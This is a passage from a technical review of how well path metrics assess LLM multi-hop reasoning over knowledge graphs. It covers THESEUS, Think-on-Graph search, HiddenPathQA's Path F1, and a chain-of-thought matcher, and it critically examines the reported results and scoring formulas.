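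For Gemma 4 on Kinship, the example may have helped mainly by showing the model when to stop. Without it, the model made three decisions on every question, although only 63 of the 101 questions need three hops and the other 38 need two. It answered 66 questions (65.3%) correctly, close to the number of three-hop questions. With the example, it averaged 2.663 decisions, close to the average reference length of 2.624, and answered 91.1% of the questions correctly.

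On single-answer MQuAKE-ST, the example raised Llama 3.1's accuracy (Hits@1) from 25.7% to 35.1%, but its path edit distance worsened slightly, from 2.170 to 2.227. Its number of decisions hardly changed. Extra edges raise the edit distance but don't affect Hits@1 if the walk still ends at the right entity. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the example had improved the model's navigation. On the other datasets, the two scores moved together. Both got worse on Kinship, and both improved very slightly on multi-answer MQuAKE-ST.

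### How far the comparison carries

Hernandez and colleagues turned off the optional "thinking" modes, in which a model writes out reasoning before it replies, and limited each reply to 64 tokens so that extra computation wouldn't favour some models. The scores therefore probably underestimate what models with such a mode can do. Llama 3.1, Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5 ran in compressed versions that store weights at about four bits each. Compression can reduce accuracy, so the table doesn't strictly compare the original models, though Ministral 3 still came out ahead.

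The questions are also easier to interpret than most real ones, because their templates closely follow the relation chain. When Hernandez and colleagues reworded the Kinship questions, all three trained agents lost accuracy, and MINERVA and MultiHopKG lost most of theirs. *The Path Matters* doesn't repeat that test with language models, so it's only a guess that a model that can read ordinary English would lose less accuracy.

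### Adding search and a written answer

Hernandez and colleagues then gave the three strongest models on single-answer MQuAKE-ST a more elaborate procedure, based on *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023). At each step, the model picks the most promising relations, then the most promising entities they lead to, and keeps a fixed number of paths, called the search width. The model then judges whether the paths contain enough information. If they do, it answers. If not, the search goes one step deeper. In the original method, a model that reaches the depth limit without enough information answers from its own knowledge.

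The procedure therefore produces two answers to score: the entity at the end of the top-ranked path, and the answer the model writes.

| Model and method | Path ends at a correct answer | Written answer correct | Path edit distance | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ministral 3 8B** | | | | |
| One edge at a time | 0.894 | – | 0.362 | 2.545 |
| Search, width 1 | 0.303 | 0.483 | 1.496 | 4.253 |
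| Search, width 3 | 0.250 | 0.490 | 1.858 | 10.100 |
| **Qwen3 8B** | | | | |
| One edge at a time | 0.824 | – | 0.520 | 2.438 |
| Search, width 1 | 0.547 | 0.700 | 1.289 | 6.295 |
| Search, width 3 | 0.393 | 0.693 | 1.684 | 12.987 |
| **Gemma 4 E4B** | | | | |
| One edge at a time | 0.728 | – | 0.680 | 2.604 |
| Search, width 1 | 0.289 | 0.412 | 1.441 | 5.381 |
| Search, width 3 | 0.152 | 0.307 | 1.931 | 5.963 |

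Search made all three models worse, even though it used more model calls. Ministral 3 fell furthest, from 89.4% to 30.3% at width 1. The cause can't be isolated from this experiment because the search procedure changed the prompts, the way the model chose edges and the stopping rule at once.

Cheng, Chew and Chen (2025), in *The Role of Exploration Modules in Small Language Models*, attributed poor graph exploration to the models' small size. They tested Think-on-Graph on five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On a dataset of complex questions, the models' average accuracy was 21.7% with the graph and 21.9% with step-by-step reasoning alone. When the much larger GPT-4.1 explored the graph for them, they scored 15.9 points higher than with reasoning alone, so the study concluded that exploration was the bottleneck. Ministral 3's 89.4% suggests that a newer model of similar size can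 choose edges well if the task is simple enough, so Think-on-Graph's procedure may be part of the bottleneck. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different graphs and models.

### What could fill the gap

At width 3, Qwen3's written answer was correct on 69.3% of the questions, but its top-ranked path ended at a correct answer on only 39.3%. So on at least 30% of the questions, the model wrote a correct answer even though its top-ranked path didn't end at one. The share is higher if some written answers were wrong when the path was right.

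Part of the gap may come from the other paths the search kept. If the second- or third-ranked path ended at the answer, the model could have found it there. Widening the search from 1 to 3 hardly changed Qwen3's written accuracy but cut its top path's accuracy by 15 points, which would make sense if good paths were often kept but ranked second or third. Other paths can't explain the whole gap, though, because gaps of 12 to 18 points remain for the three models at width 1, where the search keeps only one path.

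The model may also have found the answer partway along the top path. Suppose the search followed Ada's family to Leeds and then took another edge to the United Kingdom. The path would end at the wrong entity, but the model could still read the whole path and answer "Leeds". The endpoint score would then understate the quality of the evidence, because the search found the full reference path plus one extra edge.

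Correct answers may also come from the model's memory, which is less reassuring because the graph may then have contributed nothing. Sun and colleagues examined correct answers on three datasets and attributed roughly 20% to the model's own knowledge alone and about 7% to a mixture of that knowledge and retrieved paths. They also compared the relations on the explored paths with those in the reference queries, and found that on average 30% of the correctly answered questions had paths identical to the reference and 21% had completely different ones. They interpreted the different paths as new routes to the answer. Some may instead have been irrelevant paths alongside a remembered answer, but Sun and colleagues don't report how many of the questions with completely different paths were answered from memory.

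Canedo (2026) tested this more directly in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* by giving six larger models facts about an unrelated entity. When the prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge, their answers still scored an F1 of 0.231, compared with 0.299 with no facts and 0.627 with the right ones. When Canedo told them to use only the supplied facts, the score with unrelated facts fell to 0.005. How much a model's memory contributes to its answers therefore depends heavily on the instructions as well as on what the model knows.

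MQuAKE-ST leaves models plenty of room to answer from memory instead of using the graph. Its source, *MQuAKE*, kept only chains in which GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could recall every fact. Without a graph, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions correctly in at least one of three wordings. MQuAKE-ST also contains newly sampled paths that didn't go through this filter, so the figure doesn't transfer directly. Newer and stronger models may remember more. In *Hi-Q* (2026), which uses a different multi-hop dataset, GPT-5 answered 25.0% of the questions correctly without retrieved evidence, compared with 13.1% for GPT-4o-mini.

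Running Qwen3 on the same 1,504 questions without the graph would show how many it can answer from memory. A breakdown by question would show how often its written answer is correct but its search ends at the wrong endpoint. The published averages show only that this share is between 30 and 61%. *STEM* (2026), which describes another system for retrieving evidence from graphs, reports all four combinations: retrieval and answer both right in 83.01% of cases, only retrieval right in 4.12%, only the answer right in 7.34% and both wrong in 5.53%.

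## Path F1 on questions that hide their relations: HiddenPathQA

The wording of questions in the THESEUS datasets follows the relation chain, which makes the path easier to navigate. Jo and Choi examined ten other benchmarks and judged that all of them give away much of the path in the same way. One question in MetaQA, a dataset about films, asks who directed "the films written by the screenwriter of" *To Catch a Thief*, which almost states the full chain (written by, written by, directed by). People who don't know a graph's relation labels are unlikely to phrase a question that way. HiddenPathQA therefore uses questions that don't name the relations on the reference path.

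### From sampled paths to 1,055 questions

Jo and Choi started with paths and looked for questions to fit them. They sampled entities from 20 domains of Wikidata, including anatomy, disease, law and people, and listed paths of two to six hops that visit no entity twice. For each entity, they used the 20 paths with the rarest relation chains, to get varied questions, and another 100 chosen at random. They report 85,320 candidate paths.

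GPT-5-mini then judged whether an everyday question could summarise each path without naming its relations, and drafted one if so. In an example from its instructions, the chain father, sibling, child becomes "Who is Jack's cousin?" The instructions rule out "Which gene encodes the target that serotonin binds to?" because that wording exposes the chain.

This left 7,615 questions, which Jo and Choi reviewed by hand. They rejected a question if a reader could recover the relations by matching words or near-synonyms, if a single edge joined the two ends of the path, or if the wording misrepresented the path's meaning. They kept 1,055 questions, about 14%. Of these, 644 express a chain in a word or two, 250 ask about causes and effects, and 161 name two entities and ask what connects them.

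Some questions need fewer hops than their reference paths contain. In one, the system must name the Catholic church building that would be missing or delayed if Robert of Beverley had never existed. The reference path goes from Robert to Westminster Abbey ("notable work"), then to collegiate church ("instance of") and Catholic church building ("subclass of"). The answer, Westminster Abbey, is one edge from the start, and the other two edges only confirm what kind of building it is. The check for single edges misses this question because the answer comes before the end of the path. A system that retrieved only "notable work" could answer correctly and get an F1 of 0.5 (precision 1, recall 0.33).

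### Eight ways to search the same graph

A program builds a small graph for each question, working outwards from the topic entity to a depth of six hops. It always includes the reference path and fills the remaining space with randomly chosen edges, keeping up to ten at the topic entity and fewer further out. Every system searches the same graphs, so the comparison is fair. But the task is easier than searching all of Wikidata, and the sampling may remove other good routes to the answer.

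Jo and Choi tested eight methods:

- Think-on-Graph (ToG), PoG and FiDeLiS explore the graph one hop at a time and keep the most promising branches.
- R2-KG also explores hop by hop, but divides the work between two models. As Jo, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *R2-KG*, describe it, one model collects triples and the other either builds a final path from them or asks for more. If the evidence is still insufficient after a fixed number of rounds, the system declines to answer.
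- KARPA plans a relation chain first and then looks for similar chains in the graph.
- KAPING, which Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, introduced, ranks individual triples by how similar their text is to the question. It gives the top few to the model and never assembles them into a path.
- TieredHolistic and FlatHolistic are Jo and Choi's own methods. They show a model whole relation chains, with the types of the later entities but not their names. The model picks up to five chains, then up to five complete paths that follow them, and answers from those. FlatHolistic shows chains of every length at once. TieredHolistic starts with short ones and goes deeper if the model is unsure.

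All eight ran on both Qwen3-32B and GPT-5-mini. Qwen3's thinking mode was off and GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort was set to its minimum, so the results probably underestimate what either model can do.

### Family history and gout

One question asks which inherited disorder Luise von der Pfalz might be at risk of because of her "family history". The answer is gout, and the reference path runs through her great-grandfather:

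- (Luise von der Pfalz, father, Charles I Louis)
- (Charles I Louis, mother, Elizabeth Stuart)
- (Elizabeth Stuart, father, James VI and I)
- (James VI and I, medical condition, gout)
- (gout, subclass of, genetic disease)

The paper calls this a six-hop path, but it lists only these five edges. "Family history" has to stand for the first four, and none of their labels appears in the question. A system that chooses one edge at a time therefore has nothing in the question to indicate that it should continue to earlier generations after the first parent.

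KAPING retrieved ten triples for this question. The six that Jo and Choi list include the first two edges of the reference path, but also facts such as Luise's given name and a portrait that her father owned. None of the ten mentioned gout, and the model answered "None", which is the fifth option on every question.

FlatHolistic had 958 candidate paths with 904 different relation chains. The model picked three chains. Two followed the whole reference chain and added one more relation, "age of onset" or "has cause". The third followed the reference chain for four relations and then switched to "health specialty". The resulting path included gout, and the model chose it.

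What Path F1 would these two searches get? Jo and Choi define it only as the F1 score between the retrieved and gold relation paths. They don't explain how they handle order, repeated relations or several retrieved paths. If the score compares sets, as the relation F1 of Hernandez and colleagues does, the two "father" steps count once and the reference has four relations. The results then depend on what counts as the retrieved path:

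| Retrieved relations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAPING, the six listed triples | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| FlatHolistic, first chain | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| FlatHolistic, all three chains pooled | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Counting repeats would change little here, giving KAPING 0.36 and FlatHolistic's first chain 0.91. Pooling matters more because it penalises a system for returning several similar paths. KAPING's score is especially hard to interpret because KAPING retrieves a fixed number of triples whether the question needs two or six. If its four unlisted triples added four new, irrelevant relations, its F1 would fall to 0.29.

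### Taking away the names

Jo and Choi also ran every method on the renamed version of the benchmark, in which tokens such as E_0321 replace entity names in both the questions and the graphs. The table shows accuracy in per cent on both versions. In the first two rows, the models had no access to the graph. In the last row, they received the reference path with the question.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: original | Qwen3-32B: renamed | GPT-5-mini: original | GPT-5-mini: renamed |
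|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph, direct answer | 63.8 | 25.2 | 66.6 | 25.7 |
| No graph, step-by-step reasoning | 64.6 | 25.3 | 69.1 | 23.1 |
| FlatHolistic | 78.5 | 56.3 | 74.0 | 51.5 |
| TieredHolistic | 74.9 | 56.0 | 82.5 | 59.6 |
| R2-KG | 64.7 | 47.5 | 66.6 | 40.9 |
| PoG | 66.4 | 47.3 | 65.7 | 37.7 |
| KAPING | 69.1 | 45.4 | 70.1 | 41.7 |
| FiDeLiS | 42.7 | 31.1 | 46.6 | 34.9 |
| ToG | 50.2 | 29.0 | 55.1 | 32.4 |
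| KARPA | 40.1 | 28.0 | 44.3 | 36.0 |
| Reference path supplied | 96.5 | 91.7 | 97.9 | 90.1 |

Without the graph, the models did no better than guessing on the renamed questions, but on the original questions they beat KARPA, ToG and FiDeLiS, which had the graph. Jo and Choi suggest that bad search results overrode what the models already knew.

The last row serves as a control because the models were given the right path. They still lost 4.8 and 7.8 points without the names, so the tokens themselves make the task somewhat harder. TieredHolistic lost 22.9 points with GPT-5-mini. The rest of that loss could come from worse searches, or from the model no longer being able to answer from memory when a search failed.

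Other studies suggest that the choice of replacement names matters. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, replaced names with numbered placeholders in eleven benchmarks. On RGB, where the prompt includes retrieved documents, the scores of five models fell by 22 to 47 points. Their software had to find the names in ordinary text and missed some, which may explain part of the drop. Telling the model about the replacement made no clear difference.

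In *SYNTHWORLDS*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) instead used realistic invented names, such as "Caleb Ardent" for Geoffrey Hinton. They built two matching sets of documents from Wikidata facts, one with real names and one with invented ones. Without documents, models had an F1 of about 20 out of 100 on the real-name questions and almost 0 on the invented-name questions. When the prompt included all the necessary documents, models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. But when a retrieval system had to find the documents, it found fewer of the right ones in the set with invented names. So realistic invented names would probably make HiddenPathQA's test cleaner, but its path scores may well differ between the original and renamed questions.

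### Path F1 for the eight methods

Answer-correct path F1 is the average Path F1 over only the questions that a method answered correctly. Jo and Choi report both scores, here out of 100:

| Method | Qwen3-32B: Path F1 | Qwen3-32B: answer-correct | GPT-5-mini: Path F1 | GPT-5-mini: answer-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlatHolistic | 66.9 | 74.8 | 60.8 | 68.1 |
| TieredHolistic | 62.8 | 71.5 | 69.6 | 78.2 |
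| R2-KG | 49.2 | 54.8 | 45.8 | 51.7 |
| PoG | 45.9 | 50.0 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
| KAPING | 43.8 | 47.2 | 41.7 | 45.5 |
| FiDeLiS | 32.9 | 36.6 | 34.0 | 38.1 |
| ToG | 31.7 | 35.8 | 34.9 | 39.3 |
| KARPA | 28.6 | 31.9 | 35.4 | 39.6 |

The two Holistic methods beat R2-KG, the best of the others, by 13.6 to 23.8 points of Path F1. (The paper's text gives the range as 17 to 21 points, which doesn't match its table.) A gap of this size is good evidence that showing a model whole chains helps it find the reference path. But the small graphs hold few enough chains for a model to review them all, which wouldn't be true of Wikidata as a whole.

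A path score of 30 or 40 is hard to judge because Jo and Choi report no score for a random search. Some relations, such as "instance of" and "subclass of", appear in many reference paths, so a search can earn partial credit by chance. For example, one question was which economic sector links habitat fragmentation to the economy. The reference path goes through agriculture and uses the relations "has cause", "instance of" and "part of". KARPA retrieved mostly paths about the United Nations' development goals, but some of those also contain "instance of".

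The scores also don't show how much of the difficulty comes from hidden relations, since HiddenPathQA has no version of its questions that names them. Jo and Choi tested this more directly by rewording 100 questions from MetaQA and 100 from ComplexWebQuestions to conceal the relations. The question about the actors in films by the director of *A Bridge Too Far*, for example, became one about "a leading face in another film by the same creative mind". They kept the reference paths the same. On the ComplexWebQuestions sample, the five older graph methods in the test (all but KAPING) lost 4 to 13 points of accuracy, while the Holistic methods lost about 2 on average. Models without the graph also lost 2 to 4 points, so the new wording made the questions a little harder even when there was no path to find. The test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't directly show whether the paths got worse.

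### Are correct answers tied to the right path?

Answer-correct path F1 is higher than overall Path F1 for every method, by 7 to 9 points for the Holistic methods and 3 to 6 for the others. Jo and Choi conclude that the Holistic methods' correct answers are more strongly tied to finding the reference path.

The gap isn't a good measure of that coupling, because it also depends on how often a method is right. Let a be accuracy as a fraction, C the average Path F1 on correctly answered questions and W the average on all the others. Then:

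- Path F1 = a × C + (1 − a) × W
- C − Path F1 = (1 − a) × (C − W)
- W = (Path F1 − a × C) / (1 − a)

As the second line shows, if a method is right 90% of the time, its overall score is close to C however bad the paths for its wrong answers are, so the gap between the overall score and C has to be small. C − W is the better comparison, and W can be calculated from the published figures if the accuracy is known.

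Unfortunately, Jo and Choi don't state whether the path scores come from the original or the renamed questions. The table gives W for both possibilities:

| Method | Qwen3-32B: if original | Qwen3-32B: if renamed | GPT-5-mini: if original | GPT-5-mini: if renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlatHolistic | 38 | 57 | 40 | 53 |
| TieredHolistic | 37 | 52 | 29 | 57 |
| R2-KG | 39 | 44 | 34 | 42 |
| PoG | 38 | 42 | 32 | 38 |
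| KAPING | 36 | 41 | 33 | 39 |
| FiDeLiS | 30 | 31 | 30 | 32 |
| ToG | 28 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| KARPA | 26 | 27 | 32 | 33 |

The conclusion about coupling holds whether the scores come from the original questions or the renamed ones. If they come from the original questions, C − W is at least 28 points for the Holistic methods and at most 18 for the others. If they come from the renamed questions, it is at least 15 for the Holistic methods and at most 11 for the others.

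But TieredHolistic's failures would have very different explanations in the two cases. If the scores come from the original questions, its Path F1 with GPT-5-mini on questions it didn't answer correctly is about 29. That is no better than the other methods' Path F1 on their own failures, and would suggest that TieredHolistic mostly fails because it retrieves the wrong path. If the scores come from the renamed questions, the figure is about 57, so it often had much of the right path and still didn't reach the answer. Better searching alone would then help less.

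With Qwen3-32B, Path F1 ranks the eight methods in the same order as accuracy on the renamed questions. Accuracy on the original questions gives a different order, with KAPING above both PoG and R2-KG. The path scores might therefore come from the renamed version, but the orders could match even if they don't, because a model that can't rely on memory needs a good path to answer correctly.

These calculations assume that Path F1 covers every question, including those a system declined to answer. R2-KG with Qwen3-32B declined 14.4% of the original questions. If Path F1 excludes those, the system's W on the original questions is about 32 instead of 39.

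### Correct answers that need no path

Guessing can also produce weak coupling. KARPA with Qwen3-32B answered 28.0% of the renamed questions correctly, two points more than it would have scored by always choosing b, the most common correct letter. Most of its correct answers could have been lucky guesses. A lucky guess is as likely with a bad path as with a good one, so a method that guesses often will have similar path scores on right and wrong answers.

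The "None" option lets a system answer correctly by luck. It is the correct answer to 13.7% of the questions, or about 145. Jo and Choi made these by leaving the true answer out of the options while keeping the question and reference path. A system can get one right by finding the true answer and determining that it isn't listed, or by finding nothing at all. On another question about family history, ToG had no candidates left after the second hop, and the program recorded "None" by default. That was wrong, but it would have been the correct answer to any of the 145. Both Holistic methods also default to "None" when their searches run out.

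Correct "None" answers that result from failed searches can lower answer-correct path F1 more for less accurate methods. KARPA with GPT-5-mini answered 44.3% of the original questions correctly. If it got every "None" question right because its search had failed, those questions would make up 31% of its correct answers and lower its answer-correct path F1. They would make up at most 17% of TieredHolistic's correct answers. Scoring the "None" questions separately would show how much of the difference in coupling comes from failed searches.

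A model can also answer correctly from memory. Models that answer without the graph are right on about two thirds of the original questions, but they have no path to score, so they don't appear in the path results. A graph-based system can also fall back on memory when its search fails. ToG does this by design, and Jo and colleagues counted such answers as refusals in their study. On HiddenPathQA, an answer from memory counts towards answer-correct path F1, along with whatever path the system retrieved.

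Renaming removes most of the help from memory, but a model can still answer by matching tokens. For renamed graphs, the Holistic methods' prompts describe a token on a retrieved path as "direct evidence" for an answer option with the same token, so a model can pick that option without considering whether the relations fit the question. Matching tokens helps less when the wrong options' tokens are also on the retrieved paths, which can happen because those options come from within three hops of the answer. Only an experiment that changes the relations and keeps the tokens would show whether the model was using the path as a chain of reasoning.

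### When the model already knows what a drug treats

One question asks for which condition the drug irbesartan has "established clinical benefit". The answer is arterial hypertension, and the reference path gets there through a gene:

- (irbesartan, physically interacts with, angiotensin II receptor)
- (angiotensin II receptor, encoded by, AGTR1)
- (AGTR1, genetic association, arterial hypertension)

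The entry for irbesartan from NCATS, a centre of the US National Institutes of Health, lists hypertension as a condition the drug is meant to treat. A pharmacist who knows this would answer the question without thinking about genes. A model that has learned it can likewise skip all three steps, so the fact is a shortcut in the usual sense.

The direct fact, though, is a better reason for the answer than the reference path. The path establishes that irbesartan acts on a receptor whose gene has some association with hypertension. A drug that stimulated the receptor would have the same three edges but might make the condition worse. The important fact is that irbesartan blocks the receptor, which the NCATS entry states but the relation "physically interacts with" leaves out. Even a complete account of the mechanism would only suggest that the drug should work, whereas the question asks about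 an established benefit.

Jo and Choi rejected the similar question about thalidomide because Wikidata has a direct edge from the drug to the disease. They kept this one, presumably because their check found no such edge. The main text describes a check against all of Wikidata, while an appendix describes a check against the question's own small graph, which omits many of Wikidata's edges. Either way, a question can stay in the benchmark because the graph being checked lacks a well-known medical fact.

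The gene route is a reasonable target for testing whether a system can combine facts in a graph. The renamed version suits this test because a model can't recognise irbesartan when a token replaces its name, so it has to find some route through the graph. With the real name, a model may answer from sound medical knowledge but get a Path F1 of 0 because its search was irrelevant, which would be no reason to doubt its answer.

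## Matching written chains of thought to a knowledge graph

Some of the models that answered HiddenPathQA's questions without the graph wrote out their reasoning first. An evaluator can check this kind of text against a graph afterwards. *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduces a program that does this. The hard part is matching the sentences in a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, to the triples in a graph. Any matching mistake affects the model's score.

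### From a sentence to a triple

The program works as follows:

1. A prompt with five solved examples shows the model how to write numbered steps and finish with its answer in a fixed form. Nguyen and colleagues found that one step almost always corresponds to one triple.
2. A language encoder, Sentence-BERT, converts each step into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of sentences with similar meanings. It has already done the same for every triple, written out as a short sentence such as "Ada father Ben".
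3. The program retrieves the ten triples whose embeddings are most similar to the step's.
4. It scores those ten on names as well as meaning, and keeps the best one.
5. It checks the resulting series of triples for factual errors, coherence and a correct final answer.

The score in step 4 is an average of three numbers:

score = (s + h + t) / 3

Here, s is the similarity of the two embeddings, and h and t measure, from 0 to 1, how well the names of the triple's head and tail match the step's text. A chain has a factual error if the best triple for any step scores below 0.7. It is incoherent if a triple doesn't start where the previous one ended. Nguyen and colleagues call a chain faithful if it passes both checks and its answer is correct. They mean that the graph supports the written steps, which is different from causal faithfulness.

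In the running example, a model has to name Justin Bieber's brother. It passes if it writes that Justin is the child of Jeremy Bieber and that Jeremy is the father of Jaxon. If it instead writes as its second step that Jaxon was born in Canada, both steps are true and the answer is still right, but the chain is incoherent because nothing connects Jeremy to Jaxon.

Names make up two thirds of the score, so the relation counts for little. If a step contains both names exactly, h and t are 1, and the step passes as long as s is at least 0.1. The false statement "Ben is Ada's brother" would therefore probably pass as a match for (Ada, father, Ben). But if a step contains one name and nothing resembling the other, its score can't exceed 0.67, so it fails however close its meaning is. (This follows the formula in the paper's main text. The pseudocode compares the threshold with s alone.)

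The paper's examples include several doubtful matches. When a model wrote that Rihanna was raised in Barbados, the program matched the sentence to a triple about her nationality. When a model wrote that Helen Keller died in Connecticut, the program found the right triple, which gives her place of death as Easton. Easton is a town in Connecticut, so the step is true, but it scored 0.57 and failed.

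The program can also reject a chain for a missing step when every sentence in it is true. In one example, the model had to name the currency of the country that used the Brazilian cruzado, a former currency. It wrote two true sentences linking the cruzado to Brazil, then correctly answered "Brazilian real". Both sentences matched the same triple, and no step linked Brazil to the real, so the program rejected the chain.

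The program also searches a smaller graph than the paper's main text suggests. The main text describes Freebase, a public knowledge graph with about 126 million triples, but according to an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues merged the small graphs returned by the datasets' own reference queries and searched only those. A true step outside this merged graph has no correct triple to match, so the program will usually count it as a factual error.

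### An edit distance without substitutions

A chain can be faithful without following the reference path, as long as its triples connect the question to the answer. To measure path agreement, Nguyen and colleagues also compute an edit distance with the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to compare proteins. It lines up two sequences and leaves a gap wherever an item in one has no partner in the other. Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as the smallest number of steps to add or remove. If a and b are the two paths, this gives:

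- D(i, j) = D(i−1, j−1) if the i-th triple of a matches the j-th triple of b
- D(i, j) = 1 + min { D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) } otherwise

The THESEUS measure also allows substitutions, so the two measures can differ. For example, the walk from Ada to her father Ben and then to his birthplace, Leeds, is two edits from the reference path in THESEUS but three here, where replacing an edge counts as removing one and adding another.

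The published distances are probably percentages. They range from about 53 to 95 for questions of at most four hops, which is too high to be plain counts. The paper doesn't explain the scaling, so the distances aren't comparable with the THESEUS figures. When a question has several reference paths, the program uses the closest one, as in THESEUS.

### A "reasoning F1" that counts responses

The main score is also an F1, but it has nothing to do with the overlap between two sets of relations. The program puts each response into one of four categories: faithful, unfaithful, unstructured (the model ignored the required format) or abstained (it declined to answer). Then:

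- Precision = faithful / (faithful + unfaithful)
- Recall = faithful / all responses
- Reasoning F1 = the harmonic mean of the two

Suppose 100 responses are scored, of which 40 are faithful, 50 are unfaithful, 6 are unstructured and 4 are abstentions. Precision is 0.44, recall is 0.40 and F1 is 0.42. If every response follows the format and none abstains, F1 equals the share of faithful responses. A chain with one bad step out of four counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

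The program detects abstentions by searching for words such as "unknown", "cannot" and "sorry". A chain that mentions the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier could therefore count as an abstention.

### Recognising a valid path

Nguyen and colleagues first tested whether models can recognise a valid path by giving each one a question, its correct answer and a path to judge. They made invalid paths by swapping in random entities, shuffling the triples, or taking a path from an unrelated question. The six models, which newer ones have since replaced, were Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B and 14B, Vicuna 33B, Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo).

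On ComplexWebQuestions, the models correctly judged whether a reasoning path was valid 74.8 to 92.8% of the time when the prompt had no solved examples. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models can recognize valid reasoning. But the overall scores give equal weight to valid paths and each of the three invalid kinds, so a model that always answered "no" would get 75%. Llama 2 scored 78.0% by rejecting most paths. It rejected at least 95.9% of each invalid kind but accepted only 18.8% of the valid paths. Vicuna's results are better evidence for the conclusion, since it accepted 83.5% of the valid paths and rejected 90.2 to 99.4% of the invalid ones.

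Every model, even Vicuna, did worse when the prompt included solved examples and asked for reasoning first. With that prompt, Vicuna accepted only 19.0% of the valid paths.

The invalid paths were also easier to spot than the shortcuts that path metrics are meant to catch. None of the three kinds was designed to resemble a spurious path. The route from Ada to her mother to Leeds would be a harder test.

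### Writing a valid path

In the main experiment, the models had to write the steps themselves. Nguyen and colleagues used 1,421 questions from ComplexWebQuestions and 1,813 from GrailQA, leaving out single-hop questions. All but 35 of the ComplexWebQuestions questions and 285 of the GrailQA questions have two hops. The table gives the results for the basic prompt. The last column is calculated from the paper's recall figures.

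| Model | Answer F1 | Reasoning F1 | Gap | Correct answers without a faithful chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ComplexWebQuestions** | | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 36.45 | 25.18 | 11.27 | 31% |
| Qwen 7B | 32.52 | 19.38 | 13.14 | 40% |
| Qwen 14B | 40.39 | 27.38 | 13.01 | 32% |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.50 | 15.92 | 28.58 | 64% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.80 | 33.98 | 15.82 | 32% |
| ChatGPT | 49.85 | 37.13 | 12.72 | 26% |
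| **GrailQA** | | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 16.35 | 2.12 | 14.23 | 87% |
| Qwen 7B | 13.35 | 1.63 | 11.72 | 88% |
| Qwen 14B | 18.83 | 2.13 | 16.70 | 89% |
| Vicuna 33B | 18.26 | 0.95 | 17.31 | 95% |
| Llama 2 70B | 22.05 | 2.88 | 19.17 | 87% |
| ChatGPT | 23.69 | 4.17 | 19.52 | 82% |

The average gap is 15.76 points on ComplexWebQuestions and 16.44 on GrailQA. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that models often reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. Without Vicuna, the ComplexWebQuestions average falls to 13.19.

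The gap subtracts one score for the whole dataset from another, so it isn't the share of correct answers with bad chains. That share can be worked out from the recall figures, because both use all responses as the denominator. ChatGPT answered 48.17% of the ComplexWebQuestions set correctly and wrote faithful chains for 35.88%. By definition, a faithful chain has a correct answer, so the remaining 12.29% were correct answers without one:

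- Share of correct answers without a faithful chain = (48.17 − 35.88) / 48.17 = 26%

The share would be higher if some chains passed despite a wrong answer. This is possible, since the paper lists the Rihanna example as correct reasoning with an incorrect answer.

The shares range from 26 to 64% on ComplexWebQuestions and from 82 to 95% on GrailQA, so they differ far more between the datasets than the gaps do. Ishii, Inoue and colleagues report a share of this kind directly in *Analysis of LLM's "Spurious" Correct Answers Using Evidence Information of Multi-hop QA*, finding that as many as 31% of models' correct answers came with incorrect supporting knowledge.

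### Does the gap grow with model size?

Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that the gap grows with model size, and they suggest that larger models may know more answers without needing to reason. The results on ComplexWebQuestions don't support the size trend, since ChatGPT has a smaller gap than Qwen 7B, and Vicuna, a mid-sized model, has the largest. ChatGPT's exact place in the size order is uncertain, because the paper's figure of 175 billion parameters is an outside estimate that OpenAI had not confirmed.

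The two Qwen models are the only pair from the same family. Doubling the model size barely changed the gap on ComplexWebQuestions (13.14 to 13.01) but increased it on GrailQA (11.72 to 16.70). Reasoning scores on GrailQA are close to zero, so nearly every extra correct answer adds to the gap. On both datasets, ChatGPT had the smallest share of correct answers without a faithful chain.

Better prompts raised most models' reasoning scores but left the gap roughly the same. Including the relation chain as a plan in the solved examples raised ChatGPT's reasoning F1 on ComplexWebQuestions from 37.13 to 38.60. Sampling four responses raised it to 40.73, but Nguyen and colleagues report the maximum over the four, so some of that gain comes from having more attempts.

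### How much of the gap is matcher error?

To check the program, two PhD students examined 100 ChatGPT responses to ComplexWebQuestions. The program recognised 83.88% of the chains that the students judged faithful. When it labelled a chain faithful, the students agreed 95.42% of the time. So it rejects faithful chains more often than it accepts unfaithful ones.

A rough correction shows how much this matters. If the same error rates hold for all of ChatGPT's responses on that dataset, the true share of faithful chains is:

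- 35.88% × 0.9542 / 0.8388 = 40.8%

The difference from its answer accuracy of 48.17% would then be 7.4 points instead of 12.3, so matcher error could account for about 40% of the original difference. The correction is uncertain because the sample is small. The published percentages imply that the students judged about 50 chains faithful and that the program missed about eight of them, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 90%.

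The check also uses a narrow standard, because the students marked a chain as incorrect if any step used an entity or relation missing from the reference paths. Their agreement with the program therefore shows that the program translates sentences fairly well, but some of the chains it rejects may still be sound reasoning.

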